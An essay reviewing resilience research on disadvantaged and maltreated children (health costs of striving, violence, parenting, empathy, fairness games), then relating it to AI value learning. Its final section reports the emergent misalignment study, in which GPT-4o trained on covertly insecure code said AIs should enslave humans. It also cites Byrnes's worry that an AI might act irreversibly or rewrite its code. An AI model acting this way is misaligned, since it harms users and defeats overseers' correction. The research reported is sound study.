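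Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Family Disadvantage, Education, and Health Outcomes Among Black Youths*, followed up Brody's Georgia participants at age 31. Of the 329 they analysed, 66 had a degree. Among those whose families had struggled badly to afford basics, the odds of metabolic syndrome were 3.9 times as high for graduates as for non-graduates (confidence interval 1.003 to 15.5), so the difference could be negligible or very large. Among those who had faced little hardship, graduates had about one-sixth the odds of non-graduates. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for body mass index at 19, so it probably did not arise just because the graduates from poor homes were already heavier.

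### John Henryism and the cost of effort

The usual explanation for skin-deep resilience is "John Henryism", the epidemiologist Sherman James's term for the habit of meeting overwhelming difficulties with hard work and a single-minded determination to succeed. The name comes from John Henry, a Black railway worker in American legend who beat a steam-powered drill in a contest and then died of exhaustion. James's questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "Hard work has really helped me to get ahead in life", according to *Racialization processes and depressive symptoms among pregnant Mexican‐origin immigrant women*. He and his colleagues found that poor adults with high scores had higher blood pressure than poor adults with low scores.

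Miller and colleagues apply the idea to teenagers. A pupil at a badly funded school who looks after younger siblings needs more self-control than a richer pupil to get the same grades. Exerting self-control releases stress hormones, which normally fall when a person relaxes, but this pupil has few chances to relax. Success may bring further strain, such as isolation at university or racial discrimination at work. If hormone levels stay high for years, they could damage the heart and metabolism and alter the enzymes that attach methyl groups to DNA.

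Each step is plausible, but researchers have not confirmed the chain. In Miller's study, neither body mass nor the number of stressful events explained the faster ageing. Gaydosh and colleagues tested striving, perseverance, social isolation and stress, and none explained the graduates' higher risk. Chen and colleagues found that immune cells from graduates who had grown up in hardship reacted more strongly to a bacterial product, a sign of a tendency to inflammation. But the strength of this reaction was unrelated to whether they had metabolic syndrome. These results do not rule out an effect of years of effort, because short questionnaires may be too crude to detect it.

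Comforting but unhealthy habits could also produce both good mood and poor health. *Framing resilience linked to parental ethnic-racial socialization as hidden* describes a theory that many Black Americans live in neighbourhoods full of fast-food chains and liquor stores, which offer quick relief from stress but harm later health. Alcohol and cigarettes are an unlikely explanation in Georgia, though food could still play a part. In *Neighborhood Poverty, College Attendance, and Diverging Profiles of Substance Use*, an analysis of 452 of Brody's participants, college students from poor neighbourhoods drank and smoked less than others, yet had a higher allostatic load.

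### Tests in other groups

Edith Chen and Gregory Miller co-wrote every study of young people's health described so far in this section, and several of the studies use the same Georgia participants. They also co-wrote *Does High Self-Control Accelerate Epigenetic Aging in Low-Income Adolescents?* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covered a more varied sample of 772 American adolescents with an average age of nearly 16. It measured self-control with four questions about perseverance.

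On one of three epigenetic clocks, adolescents of colour with the top score looked half a year older than those with lower scores. The other two clocks showed no difference. There was no significant link among White adolescents either, but only 11 of them had the top score, so the study could easily have missed one. Among adolescents of colour, the link appeared only in neighbourhoods where people did not trust or help one another. A sense of belonging at school made no such difference. If these results hold up, supportive neighbours may reduce the harm to health that comes with perseverance.

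Frazier, Guyer and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between adolescent adversity and young adult depression symptoms and allostatic load*, provide a more independent test. They followed Mexican-origin families in California and published their analysis plan in advance. Among the 208 young adults they analysed at age 26, those with few depressive symptoms after an adolescence of economic hardship tended to have a high allostatic load, as the hypothesis predicts. After an easier adolescence, those with more depressive symptoms had a high load. The p-value for this interaction was 0.03, which would double to 0.06 after correcting for the two kinds of adversity studied. Discrimination in adolescence did not predict allostatic load, which fits poorly with an explanation that relies partly on discrimination.

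Studies of older adults are mixed:

- Jiang, Gómez and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the John Henryism Hypothesis on Cardiometabolic Health Among Older African Americans*, studied 170 people with an average age of 67. Those with higher John Henryism had more signs of metabolic syndrome if their parents had little education.
- Thomas Tobin and Thorpe (2019), in *Do Psychosocial Resources Confer Physiological Risk?*, found that Black men with the most psychological and social resources were the most likely to have a high allostatic load. The pattern appeared in older men but not younger ones.
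- In *An Examination of John Henryism in Adults Living with Sickle Cell Disease*, which covered 274 people, those with high John Henryism had slightly lower diastolic blood pressure but slept worse.

Self-control does not seem to harm people in general. *Life-Course Persistent Antisocial Behavior and Accelerated Biological Aging* reports that members of the Dunedin cohort who had poor self-control as young children showed more signs of ageing in midlife. *Self-control is associated with health-relevant disparities in buccal DNA-methylation measures* found no link between self-control and epigenetic ageing in children and adolescents. These studies are consistent with the skin-deep hypothesis, which predicts harm only for the disadvantaged, and they suggest that any harm comes from the conditions in which people have to exert self-control.

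In all of these studies, some other difference could explain what looks like an effect of success. For example, disadvantaged teenagers who work very hard may have more family duties than their classmates, and those duties could themselves be a strain. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by studying a French school reform, in which the law rather than pupils' ambition decided who stayed in school longer. They report that, among people from poor families, those born late enough to have to stay on had higher blood pressure as adults than those born earlier. The two groups also grew up at slightly different times, so the extra schooling may not be the only cause. If the extra schooling did raise blood pressure, this kind of harm to health is not limited to American minorities.

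### Distress behind good behaviour

Luthar's 1991 study of inner-city ninth-graders, *Vulnerability and resilience*, found that pupils who did well at school despite high stress were significantly more depressed and anxious than competent pupils under little stress. This comparison cannot show that success caused the distress, because the stress alone could have caused it. To test whether success contributed, researchers also need to compare these pupils with less competent ones under the same stress.

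The Georgia study allows that comparison, and its results are more encouraging. Among children from very disadvantaged families, those whom teachers had rated highly were much less depressed at 19 than those rated poorly. They also reported fewer symptoms than highly rated children from better-off families, the opposite of what Luthar found. The two studies measured different kinds of adversity at different ages, which may explain the conflict. People who pride themselves on their determination may also be reluctant to admit feeling depressed.

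Education does not reliably improve mood either. The review *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* describes one study in which highly educated Black men became more depressed over time, and another in which highly educated Black women had more suicidal thoughts. Depression questionnaires may not measure some other drawbacks, such as the distance many resilient adults on Kauai kept from their families.

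### How far the costs reduce the success

For most people, these harms seem to reduce the benefits of success without cancelling them. If Gaydosh's estimates are right, and the degree itself causes the difference, 9 of every 100 very disadvantaged Black graduates have metabolic syndrome because they finished college. Another 34 would have had it anyway, and 57 do not have it. The graduates as a group are also less depressed, and they have whatever income and choices a degree brings. Gaydosh and colleagues warn that it would be "erroneous" to conclude that people should avoid upward mobility, and argue for making it less stressful. The harms could prove greater later, because the Georgia participants were only 31 at the latest follow-up and most heart disease develops decades after that.

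The physical strain on these children also weakens the case that their development was robust. A girl who gets good grades in a bad school may seem unharmed by it, even though she has made up for its shortcomings through extra effort and physical strain. The strong stress reactions of the Bucharest children who were doing well may be a sign of similar strain.

A study that measures only conduct would not detect these costs. Among the 489 young people in Georgia, the correlation between allostatic load and a combined measure of conduct problems and substance use was 0.000, so a researcher could not have used their behavior to predict which of them were under the most physical strain.

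## Whether well-adjusted adults also have good values

Resilience researchers mostly record grades, jobs, arrests, symptoms and relationships. These measures show whether someone raised in adversity meets the ordinary expectations of adult life, but they leave out values, meaning what a person cares about and acts on even when that requires sacrifice. Few of these researchers have tried to measure values.

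The Kauai study came closer than most to measuring values. At 18, the resilient group scored as more nurturing, more responsible and keener to achieve on a personality questionnaire than the high-risk teenagers who had developed problems. The ratings at 32 also covered how participants got on with their children. But the troubled group included delinquents, who were almost certain to score lower on responsibility, and the ratings of parenting relied on court records and the parents' own accounts.

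Werner also noticed that most of the resilient children had needed to help someone else at some point, for instance by running the household while a parent was ill. She calls this "required helpfulness". Such duties might have taught them to care about others, but she does not say how many of the troubled children had them too.

### Good conduct without good values

People can behave well out of prudence. Suppose that in one group of 100 adults, 70 obey the law because they don't want to hurt anyone and 20 because they are afraid of prison, while in another group the numbers are 50 and 40. Both groups have 90 law-abiding members, so their arrest records look the same. The lower arrest figures in the Perry preschool group could therefore mean that its members cared more about other people or that they had more to lose from being arrested. Among the Romanian adoptees in Britain, most teenagers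 whose parents rated them as showing little concern for others did not have conduct disorder.

Adjustment also depends on what a society expects. A clerk who efficiently processes deportation orders for a persecuted minority, has a happy marriage and sleeps well would pass most tests of resilience, while a neighbour who goes to prison for hiding one of the families would fail at least one. Werner acknowledges that most resilience research comes from competitive economies that prize "acquisitiveness, assertiveness, and mobility", so its standards partly reflect what those economies reward. Most of the cohorts also grew up in peaceful countries, and their records cannot show who would refuse a cruel order.

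Serious violence tells us more about a person's values than a clean record does, although someone who cares about others may still lose control. Researchers have therefore learned most about the values of maltreated children by counting how many later harm someone.

### Violence among abused and neglected children

The "cycle of violence" is the hypothesis that children who suffer violence become violent themselves. Widom and Maxfield (2001), in *An Update on the "Cycle of Violence"*, tested it with the Midwestern cohort that McGloin, DuMont and their colleagues used to study resilience. They compared the arrest records of 908 people whom courts had recognised as abused or neglected in childhood with those of 667 matched people, when both groups averaged about 32 years old.

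| Share with an arrest | Abused or neglected | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| As a juvenile | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| As an adult | 41.6% | 32.5% |
| For a violent crime | 18.1% | 13.9% |
| For a violent crime, men | 28.4% | 24.2% (difference not significant) |
| For a violent crime, women | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| For a violent crime, Black participants | 34.2% | 21.8% |
| For a violent crime, White participants | 11.0% | 9.7% (difference not significant) |

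More than four in five of the maltreated group had no arrest for violence. About 18% did, compared with about 14% of the comparison group, a difference of about 4 percentage points (rough confidence interval 1 to 8). If the comparison group shows how the maltreated children would have turned out without the maltreatment, about 14 of every 18 who were arrested for violence would have been arrested for it anyway.

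Neglected children had almost the same rate of arrests for violent crimes (20.2 per cent) as physically abused children (21.1 per cent). Only 76 children had suffered physical abuse alone, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that children can become violent without a violent example, although the name "cycle of violence" implies that they copy what their parents do to them.

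Arrests reflect real conduct, so they are more convincing evidence than a questionnaire about kindness, but they also depend on whom the police watch. Widom and Maxfield could only speculate about why maltreatment went with more violent arrests among Black participants but hardly any more among White ones. They suggested poverty, neighbourhood violence, less access to counselling and different treatment by the juvenile authorities. Of these, only different treatment by the authorities could raise the arrest figures without any difference in behaviour.

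Other evidence makes it unlikely that policing explains the whole link. Widom and Maxfield describe a study in Rochester, New York, in which maltreated children also reported committing more violence, even after the researchers controlled for social class and family structure. In *Childhood victimization and delinquency, adult criminality, and violent criminal behavior*, English, Widom and Brandford (2002) found more arrests among abused and neglected young people in all three ethnic groups they studied (White, Black and Native American).

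### Whether abused children become abusive parents

How people treat their own children is a more intimate test of their values, because much of it happens in private. Widom, Czaja and DuMont (2015), in *Intergenerational transmission of child abuse and neglect*, followed the same cohort to an average age of 47. They searched child protection records, asked the parents what they had done, and asked many of the parents' children, then about 23, what had happened to them.

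| Source and type of maltreatment | Parent was abused or neglected | Comparison parent |
|---|---|---|
| Official records: physical abuse | 6.9% | 5.4% (not significant) |
| Official records: sexual abuse | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Official records: neglect | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Parents' answers: physical abuse | 26.4% | 23.9% (not significant) |
| Parents' answers: neglect, first questionnaire | 53.2% | 51.4% (not significant) |
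| Parents' answers: neglect, second questionnaire | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Children's answers: sexual abuse, one of four measures | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Children's answers: neglect, one of three measures | 69.0% | 59.0% |

None of the three sources showed a significant excess of physical abuse, the type that the idea of a cycle mostly concerns. The excess of neglect was more consistent. The children's reports of sexual abuse are harder to interpret, because the other three measures showed no significant difference and the abuser may not have been the parent.

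Official records overstate the difference if agencies watch some families more closely. Widom and colleagues checked this by looking only at parents who admitted some abuse or neglect. Agencies had a report on 30.9 per cent of those who had been maltreated as children, but on 15.0 per cent of the others. If the two groups mistreated their children equally often and differed only in this rate of detection, official reports would be 2.1 times as common in the maltreated group (30.9 / 15.0). Reports of any kind of maltreatment were actually 1.8 times as common (21.4 against 11.7 per cent), so closer watching could explain the whole excess in the records.

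This explanation may be wrong, however. The questionnaires counted fairly mild failings, and about 90 per cent of the children in each group reported at least one kind of maltreatment or official concern. If, among the parents who admitted something, the maltreated parents had done worse things than the comparison parents, agencies would have had good reason to notice them more often.

Deseret News' *Child Abuse and Neglect Are Intergenerational Problems* (2026), an opinion article, describes Californian research on maltreatment across generations. Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University, and his colleagues found that particular types of maltreatment recur. For example, parents who had suffered sexual abuse were more likely to have children who suffered it. This counts against the explanation that these families are only watched more closely, because closer watching should raise reports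 of every type. Transmission was also about as strong when the original abuser was not a biological parent, which counts against a purely genetic explanation.

The same research found that 70 to 80 per cent of children with confirmed maltreatment had a parent with earlier child protection contact. This does not mean that 70 to 80 per cent of maltreated children grow up to have maltreated children. The difference is clear in Madigan, Turgeon and Racine (2025), in *Patterns of continuity and discontinuity of childhood maltreatment across generations*, who combined 30 studies covering 76,047 pairs of parents and children. They estimated that in 17.1 per cent of pairs both had suffered maltreatment, in 23.6 per cent only the parent had, in 11.4 per cent only the child had, and in 47.8 per cent neither had. From these figures:

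- 60 per cent of maltreated children had a maltreated parent: 17.1 / (17.1 + 11.4).
- 42 per cent of maltreated parents had a maltreated child: 17.1 / (17.1 + 23.6).
- 19 per cent of other parents had a maltreated child: 11.4 / (11.4 + 47.8).

The 42 per cent figure probably overstates how many victims become abusers, since Madigan and colleagues also counted children mistreated by someone other than the parent. Studies that asked about both generations at the same time found more repetition than those that followed families over time, perhaps because the same person often described both childhoods. In an Australian study of official records covering 32,574 parent-child pairs, about 24 per cent of maltreated parents had a child known to have been maltreated, compared with 3 per cent of other parents. In both sets of figures, most maltreated parents had no child known to have been maltreated,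 but their children were still at much higher risk.

Neglecting a child is also weaker evidence of bad values than beating one. A mother who leaves her six-year-old alone because she would lose her job if she stayed home may care as much about her child as a mother who can afford a babysitter.

### Empathy in people who suffered as children

A person can avoid harming anyone and still be indifferent to other people. Psychologists usually look for concern for others by measuring empathy, which they divide into recognising what someone feels (cognitive empathy) and responding to it emotionally (affective empathy).

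Benoit, Maheux and colleagues (2026) summarise the reviews in *Empathy and mentalization as mediators between childhood maltreatment and social decision-making*. Most studies link childhood adversity to worse cognitive empathy, but some link it to lower affective empathy, some to higher, and some find no link. A meta-analysis found that maltreated people scored lower on both kinds of empathy, although the result for affective empathy depended on how researchers measured it. Other meta-analyses link maltreatment and harmful care to more antisocial behaviour. In one study of adolescents, maltreatment was associated with less helping and sharing, and lower empathy and gratitude accounted for part of the link.

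Lower cognitive empathy does not necessarily mean less concern for others. Someone who reads people badly may still be kind, if clumsy, and a con artist needs to read people well. Callous-unemotional traits are more relevant to values, but their link with early deprivation is uncertain. Boys in the Bucharest trial had lower scores if they went to foster care, but longer stays in an institution did not clearly raise scores among the adoptees in Britain.

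The psychologists Ervin Staub and Johanna Vollhardt use the phrase "altruism born of suffering" for the idea that people who have suffered may become more willing to help others, especially those in the same situation. A rape survivor, for example, may find it easier to imagine what another victim is going through. Staub and Vollhardt think this effect is more likely when the victim has also had support and a chance to heal, and they do not expect suffering alone to produce it.

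Greenberg, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Elevated empathy in adults following childhood trauma*, gave empathy questionnaires to two online samples of 387 and 442 adults. In both, people who recalled a childhood trauma described themselves as more emotionally responsive to others than those who did not. In the second sample, they also rated themselves better at seeing other people's point of view. Childhood trauma explained 1 to 3 per cent of the variance in the scores that differed, equivalent to an effect size of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

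In these samples, "trauma" included a death in the family, parents' divorce and any other upheaval that people thought had shaped them, so it was often not a bad upbringing. About four in five participants had experienced at least one of these events. In the second sample, people who rated a bereavement as more severe reported more concern for others (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation for violence was only 0.11 and could be due to chance. People who think of themselves as sensitive may remember more events as traumatic and rate their own empathy more highly, which would produce a link between trauma and empathy even if trauma had no effect on empathy.

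Benz, Dimitroff and colleagues (2023), in *Increased empathic distress in adults is associated with higher levels of childhood maltreatment*, used a questionnaire specifically about abuse and neglect. Their 228 German-speaking participants were mostly women, and some participants came from online trauma forums. Those who recalled more maltreatment were more likely to feel upset and overwhelmed by other people's suffering, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 for the different types of abuse and neglect. But they reported no more concern for the person suffering. Someone who feels overwhelmed may leave the room instead of helping.

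Benz and colleagues also let participants give part of their €5 payment to a charity. People who recalled more sexual abuse gave somewhat more (a correlation of 0.22). The links with other types of maltreatment were weaker and did not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Giving away a euro or two is a small but real sacrifice, and none of the questionnaire's empathy scores predicted how much people gave. This is a good reason to be cautious about Greenberg and colleagues' results, which rely entirely on how people describe themselves.

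The economist Michal Bauer and colleagues asked more than 1,000 children and adults in Georgia and Sierra Leone to choose how to divide rewards with other people. *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (2014) reports that greater exposure to war led participants to make more equal choices with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. The effect appeared mainly in people affected by war between the ages of about 7 and 20.

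War exposure is a poor model of bad parenting, because a child whose village is attacked may have loving parents, and the danger may bring neighbours together. But the result does show that hardship can strengthen one value without making a person better in general. Someone who shares equally with neighbours may still support cruelty towards people on the other side.

### Trials that measured fairness and generosity

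None of these comparisons can separate the effects of upbringing on values from those of genes. Two randomised trials offer better evidence, although they dealt with poverty, not abuse.

A German trial offered mentors to children from poorer families. Fabian Kosse and colleagues measured the children's prosociality, their tendency to help, share and trust, by combining games in which the children could give things away with answers from the children and their mothers. *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020) reports that the children offered mentors became more prosocial than the others and remained so two years later. Poorer children had started out less prosocial than children from better-off families, and the gain was large enough to close that gap.

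The games make this result more convincing than questionnaires alone would, though mothers who were grateful for the mentor may have described their children more favourably. If the result is right, an ordinary adult who spends time with a child can affect how the child treats other people. It also means that the less generous children in the control group could still have become more generous, since the mentored children were already at primary school when the mentors arrived.

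The other trial is the Abecedarian Project, which gave poor children full-time educational care from infancy. In *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018) tested 78 of the original participants at ages 39 to 45 with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $20, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The participants always played the second role. They believed each offer came from a different person, but a computer selected the offers.

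Only some participants received many offers that favoured them, so the main comparison is between 25 people from the programme and 15 from the control group.

| Offer | Rejected by programme group | Rejected by control group |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 48.3% | 42.7% |
| Exactly half | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| More than half | 43.4% | 4.5% |

People in both groups often rejected offers that were unfair to them. The programme group also rejected many offers that were unfair to the other player, which is rare. Luo and colleagues describe such choices with a formula for how much an offer of *s* dollars is worth to a person:

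U = s − α × max(10 − s, 0) − β × max(s − 10, 0)

Here α is how much a person dislikes getting less than half ("envy") and β is how much they dislike getting more than half ("guilt"). For an offer of $14, U = 14 − 4β. Rejecting it gives zero, so a person will usually turn down the $14 only if β is above 3.5, meaning that each dollar above half feels worse than losing $3.50. The programme group had higher guilt scores than the control group, but similar envy scores.

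The gap in rejecting generous offers is about 39 percentage points, with a rough confidence interval of 21 to 56, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The values behind the rejections are less clear. Refusing $14 also takes $6 away from a person who has just been generous. Luo and colleagues interpret the refusals as enforcing a norm of equality, but they also mention that people in some small societies refuse large gifts to avoid being in debt. Participants also knew that only one of their 60 rounds, picked at random, would decide their payment, so refusing $14 cost them just 23 cents on average ($14/60).

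A second game gave no sign that the programme had made people more trusting. Participants received $20 in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to a partner. The partner received three times the amount sent and decided how much to return. The programme group sent 51 per cent and the control group 46 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The control group had grown up poor and had received only basic support such as nutrition and health care, yet its members accepted generous offers about as readily as 252 adults recruited in Virginia. Poverty had not made them unusually selfish by this measure, so the programme seems to have produced an uncommon attitude to fairness rather than repaired one that poverty had damaged.

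Economic games can understate how generous maltreated people are. Benoit and colleagues report that maltreated people tend to see others as less trustworthy and are slower to change their minds when a partner treats them well. They may therefore send little money in a trust game because they expect betrayal, yet be generous when no trust is needed.

### How far good values survive a bad upbringing

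The best-supported version of the claim is that most abused or neglected children do not become violent criminals, and that many raise children without repeating what happened to them. This is based on how people actually behaved over decades. Maltreated people were still more likely than others to commit crimes and to neglect their children, so bad care may affect values.

Much less evidence supports the claim that maltreated children grow up to care about others as much as anyone else does. Questionnaire results conflict and do not reliably predict generosity, and the games involve small sums. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to compare people who have childhood records of abuse or neglect with a matched group who do not, and measure the large sacrifices each group makes for others, such as spending years looking after a sick relative or losing a job for reporting fraud.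 None of the studies described here made this comparison.

The comparison groups are not a high standard of goodness. In Widom's cohort, a third of the people with no record of maltreatment had been arrested as adults, and nearly a quarter of the parents among them admitted to severe violence against a child. A maltreated child who turns out no worse than these people has avoided extra harm, but may not have acquired good values.

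## What the findings say about AI systems that learn values

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. It is difficult because developers train modern systems with data and rewards instead of writing goals into their code, and a system may learn something different from what its developers intended.

Children learn their values, as some AI systems do, so some AI researchers look to human upbringing for clues. Resilience research could support an optimistic argument that learning values may be a robust process, because many people turn out decent after a bad childhood. On this argument, developers may not need to give an AI a careful upbringing. None of the main participants in this debate makes the whole argument. AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope supply some of the steps, and the others are a reconstruction.

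| Step | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| People form their values during their lifetimes, by learning | Turner and Pope |
| Many people behave decently despite poor care | Resilience researchers |
| The way people form values is therefore robust to poor care | Reconstruction |
| AI training already resembles learning in the brain | Pope |
| AI training therefore needs no careful upbringing | Reconstruction |

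The third step is already shaky, because most resilience studies measured adjustment and only a few measured values.

### Turner and Pope on human values as evidence

In a 2022 essay, Turner discusses the old puzzle in alignment theory of how to build an AI that wants to make diamonds. Theorists had approached it by imagining idealised mathematical agents. Turner points out that some people already care about diamonds, so there must be a real explanation of how their brains came to do so. The puzzle about idealised agents, however, may have no solution.

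Turner asks readers to imagine an alien who has forgotten how its species solved alignment but leaves behind a few billion "protein computers", some of which share human values. He argues that alignment researchers would stop all their other work to study these computers, and that people are such computers.

According to shard theory, Turner and Pope's own account of how values form, the brain starts with fairly crude reward circuits, and experience builds many separate tendencies, or shards, each active in particular situations. For example, a girl whose parents praise her for comforting her brother may start to comfort other people who cry, and may still do it years later when nobody is there to praise her.

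This makes human development worth studying, but not reassuring about AI. Turner rejects the argument that, because alignment works well for people, it will probably work for somewhat smarter machines. He wants to know which influences affect the values people end up with. For that purpose, a Romanian institution is as informative as a loving home, because it shows what happens when some of the usual influences are missing.

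Critics of Turner's essay replied that people may treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power. Someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might not learn to care about others. Defenders answered that parents love children far weaker than themselves, and that some people care deeply about animals. They also found it encouraging that people differ so much. Picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of selection (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so if that person is much kinder than average, a designer may be able to strengthen whatever produced the kindness.

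But designers can select only for what they can measure. If values follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people will be about 3.24 standard deviations above average. If the available test has a correlation of only 0.3 with real values, the person with the top score will on average be just

0.3 × 3.24 = 0.97

standard deviations above average. Resilience researchers do not yet have a good test of values.

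Pope told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, why shard theorists do not try to copy human childhoods. He thinks that current training, in which a model first learns to predict text and then learns from rewards, is already very similar to learning in the brain. Making it more similar would either matter little or do harm. A person can think about moral philosophy for a while and privately adopt a completely different morality, and Pope would not want an AI to be able to do that. He preferred the way GPT-4 worked, because its parameters changed only when developers trained it on inputs and outputs they could see. (A model that reasons at length before answering can still reach a new moral conclusion without any change to its parameters.)

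Pope's case against copying childhood does not assume that upbringing makes no difference. His own project at the time was a tool for finding changes in behaviour that developers had not expected, which is useful only if training can alter a model's values by accident. Suppose researchers take thousands of conversations with a model from before and after retraining, sort them by theme, and find that 80 per cent of those expressing a liking for geese come from the retrained version. The retraining has probably made the model more positive about geese, although nobody thought to check for that.

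### Why a loving home may not be enough

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the idea of raising an AI like a child. He compared it to a science-fiction story in which a captain finds a lever that makes an alien ship dematerialise. The captain pries the lever off and takes it home, expecting it to make his own ship dematerialise too. Yudkowsky argued that kind parents are like the lever, and that the machinery that responds to them is inside the child.

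Yudkowsky supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more complicated genes than one that always has thick fur, because it also needs a way to sense the cold and respond to it. Someone who sees only the cold and the fur may conclude that the cold alone produced the fur. In the same way, a child who responds to kindness with kindness needs a brain that evolved to do so. Yudkowsky gives the example of a lizard, which would not gain a human education from being sent to college. He also notes that abused children are more likely than others to abuse their own children, but that many grow up to be upstanding adults. To him, this shows how much human nature contributes, and it gives no reason to expect the same of a machine.

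The economist Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would still depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky agreed that it would, but only in the way its programmers had built it to. He was imagining programmers who wrote each response line by line. Developers don't build today's systems that way, but his argument still holds because a network's design and the way it learns determine what it learns from experience. In one thought experiment from these debates, an AI raised in a loving household finds a chessboard, spends ten years playing against itself, and learns a great deal that did not come from the family.

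Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with Yudkowsky but gives experience a larger role. He proposes that an AI would develop concern for others if it had suitable life experience and suitable social instincts, meaning the inborn circuits that make people want company, feel compassion or enjoy approval. Without those instincts, he expects that raising an AI in a loving family would work about as well as raising a wolf, a chimpanzee or a rock in one. Researchers would first have to work out how the human instincts operate, and preferably leave out the ones that produce spite and the lust for power.

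In a January 2026 revision, Byrnes added that even a well-designed childhood may not matter for long. Parents often shape a child who lives with them, but the child then moves to a distant city and adopts whatever habits and beliefs suit life there. He expects an AI that keeps learning to do the same, so he starts by assuming that its instincts and the real world will decide how it ends up. The Kauai study gives this some support, since the childhood home had only a modest direct link to how people were doing as adults.

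Byrnes calls this assumption oversimplified. People from very different cultures and religions have different ideas of a good life, and he cites feral children and Romania's orphanages as more extreme cases in which childhood mattered. He also thinks an AI's early training could matter more than a human childhood. An AI might take irreversible actions before later experience corrects it, or rewrite its own code to make its early desires permanent.

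### Genes, imitation and care

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that shard theory portrays the newborn brain as too blank. He cites a 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 0.49 and shared environment usually had little effect. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also partly heritable, and the heritability of some traits rises with age. Miller thinks this contradicts the claim that people build their values by learning from a few crude rewards.

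It contradicts an extreme version of that claim, but genes can also influence values through learning. Babies of six to nine months pay more attention to films of snakes than of elephants, as measured by a larger drop in heart rate, but they do not seem afraid. A child who inherits a stronger tendency to look at snakes will notice more frightening things about them and may be more likely to develop a phobia, which would then be both learned and heritable. Concern for others could develop similarly if some babies find faces or other people's distress especially hard to ignore.

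The more Miller's evidence supports the third step of the optimistic argument, the less it supports the fifth. If families have little effect on their children's values, then values are fairly robust to differences in upbringing, at least within the range of homes that twin studies cover. But the same studies suggest that this robustness comes partly from genes, which an AI does not have.

Parents may also pass on many of their values without trying to. In an online discussion of how far child-rearing can guide AI training, one participant claimed that people raise good children because they understand how children learn. Another doubted this, arguing that children copy adults who are paying them no attention and that growing up with plenty of food may change a person's whole outlook. If researchers paid parents to raise children who loved the piano, the sceptic guessed, perhaps 35 per cent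 of the children would do so, compared with 3 per cent normally, so most still would not. The reply was that AI developers have an advantage over parents because they choose the rewards, which in a child are set by the brain.

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik puts more weight on care. She argues that caregivers have always faced the alignment problem, since they raise intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can change or reject them. Each generation grows up in a slightly different world, so a perfect copy of the parents' values would serve it badly. Good caregivers pass on what they know and give children a safe place to experiment. If truly autonomous AI systems ever exist, Gopnik thinks people will have to care for them and help them form goals of their own.

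Her standard of success differs from that of most alignment researchers, who would not usually count an AI that rejected its designers' values as a success. It also differs from the standards in resilience research. A girl from a violent family who decides never to hit anyone has rejected something her parents taught her, which is what resilience researchers hope to see.

The review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* discusses De Kai's book *Raising AI*, which argues that people should think of AI as something they are bringing up rather than an enemy to defend against. The reviewer accepts this but thinks De Kai is wrong about who the parents are. Parents usually know which children are theirs, whereas a language model learns from millions of writers who never meant to raise anything, and from a company that decides which of their words to use.

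### What comparisons between children cannot detect

Resilience researchers compare children with other children, and nearly all children have human social drives. A study can therefore measure the effect of better or worse care on a mind that has these drives, but not the effect of the drives themselves. Here is an example with invented scores for concern for others:

| | Poor care | Good care |
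|---|---|---|
| With human social drives | 60 | 70 |
| Without them | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who studies only children sees only the first row. Care makes a difference of 10 points there, and most of the concern remains without it, so development looks robust. The researcher's data would be the same with almost any numbers in the second row. Heritability estimates don't help either, because a drive that everyone has in equal strength contributes nothing to heritability.

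Learning from human writing might do for an AI what inherited social drives do for a child. People with those drives wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and it is full of apologies, promises, grief and advice on how to treat a friend. A model that learns to predict this text must learn a good deal about how caring people behave. This knowledge could give it a starting point that a wolf or a chess program lacks, and it makes current language models a less extreme case than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

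But the same text contains swindlers, torturers and fictional robots that kill their makers, and a model has to predict them too. A child with normal social drives tends to find another person's pain unpleasant, whereas learning to predict text does not by itself make a model favor the kind character over the cruel one. Developers try to add that preference in later training, and experiments are needed to find out how firmly it holds.

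### Experiments with bad training data

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small amount of bad training in one area can affect a model's conduct in others. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

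Another AI model judged about 20 per cent of the answers to eight selected questions to be misaligned. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent, so the 20 per cent overstates how often the model misbehaved. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

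They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model showed almost no misalignment, so the flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment in the first model. One explanation is that deceiving a user fits a malicious character, and training on the original requests made the model more likely to behave like that character everywhere.

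The bad training was tiny compared with what came before it. If each example was 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the whole set came to 1.8 million tokens. A model already trained on 10 trillion tokens would have seen more than five million times as much text. The earlier training did not protect the model, though examples that come last and all push in the same direction have influence far out of proportion to their number.

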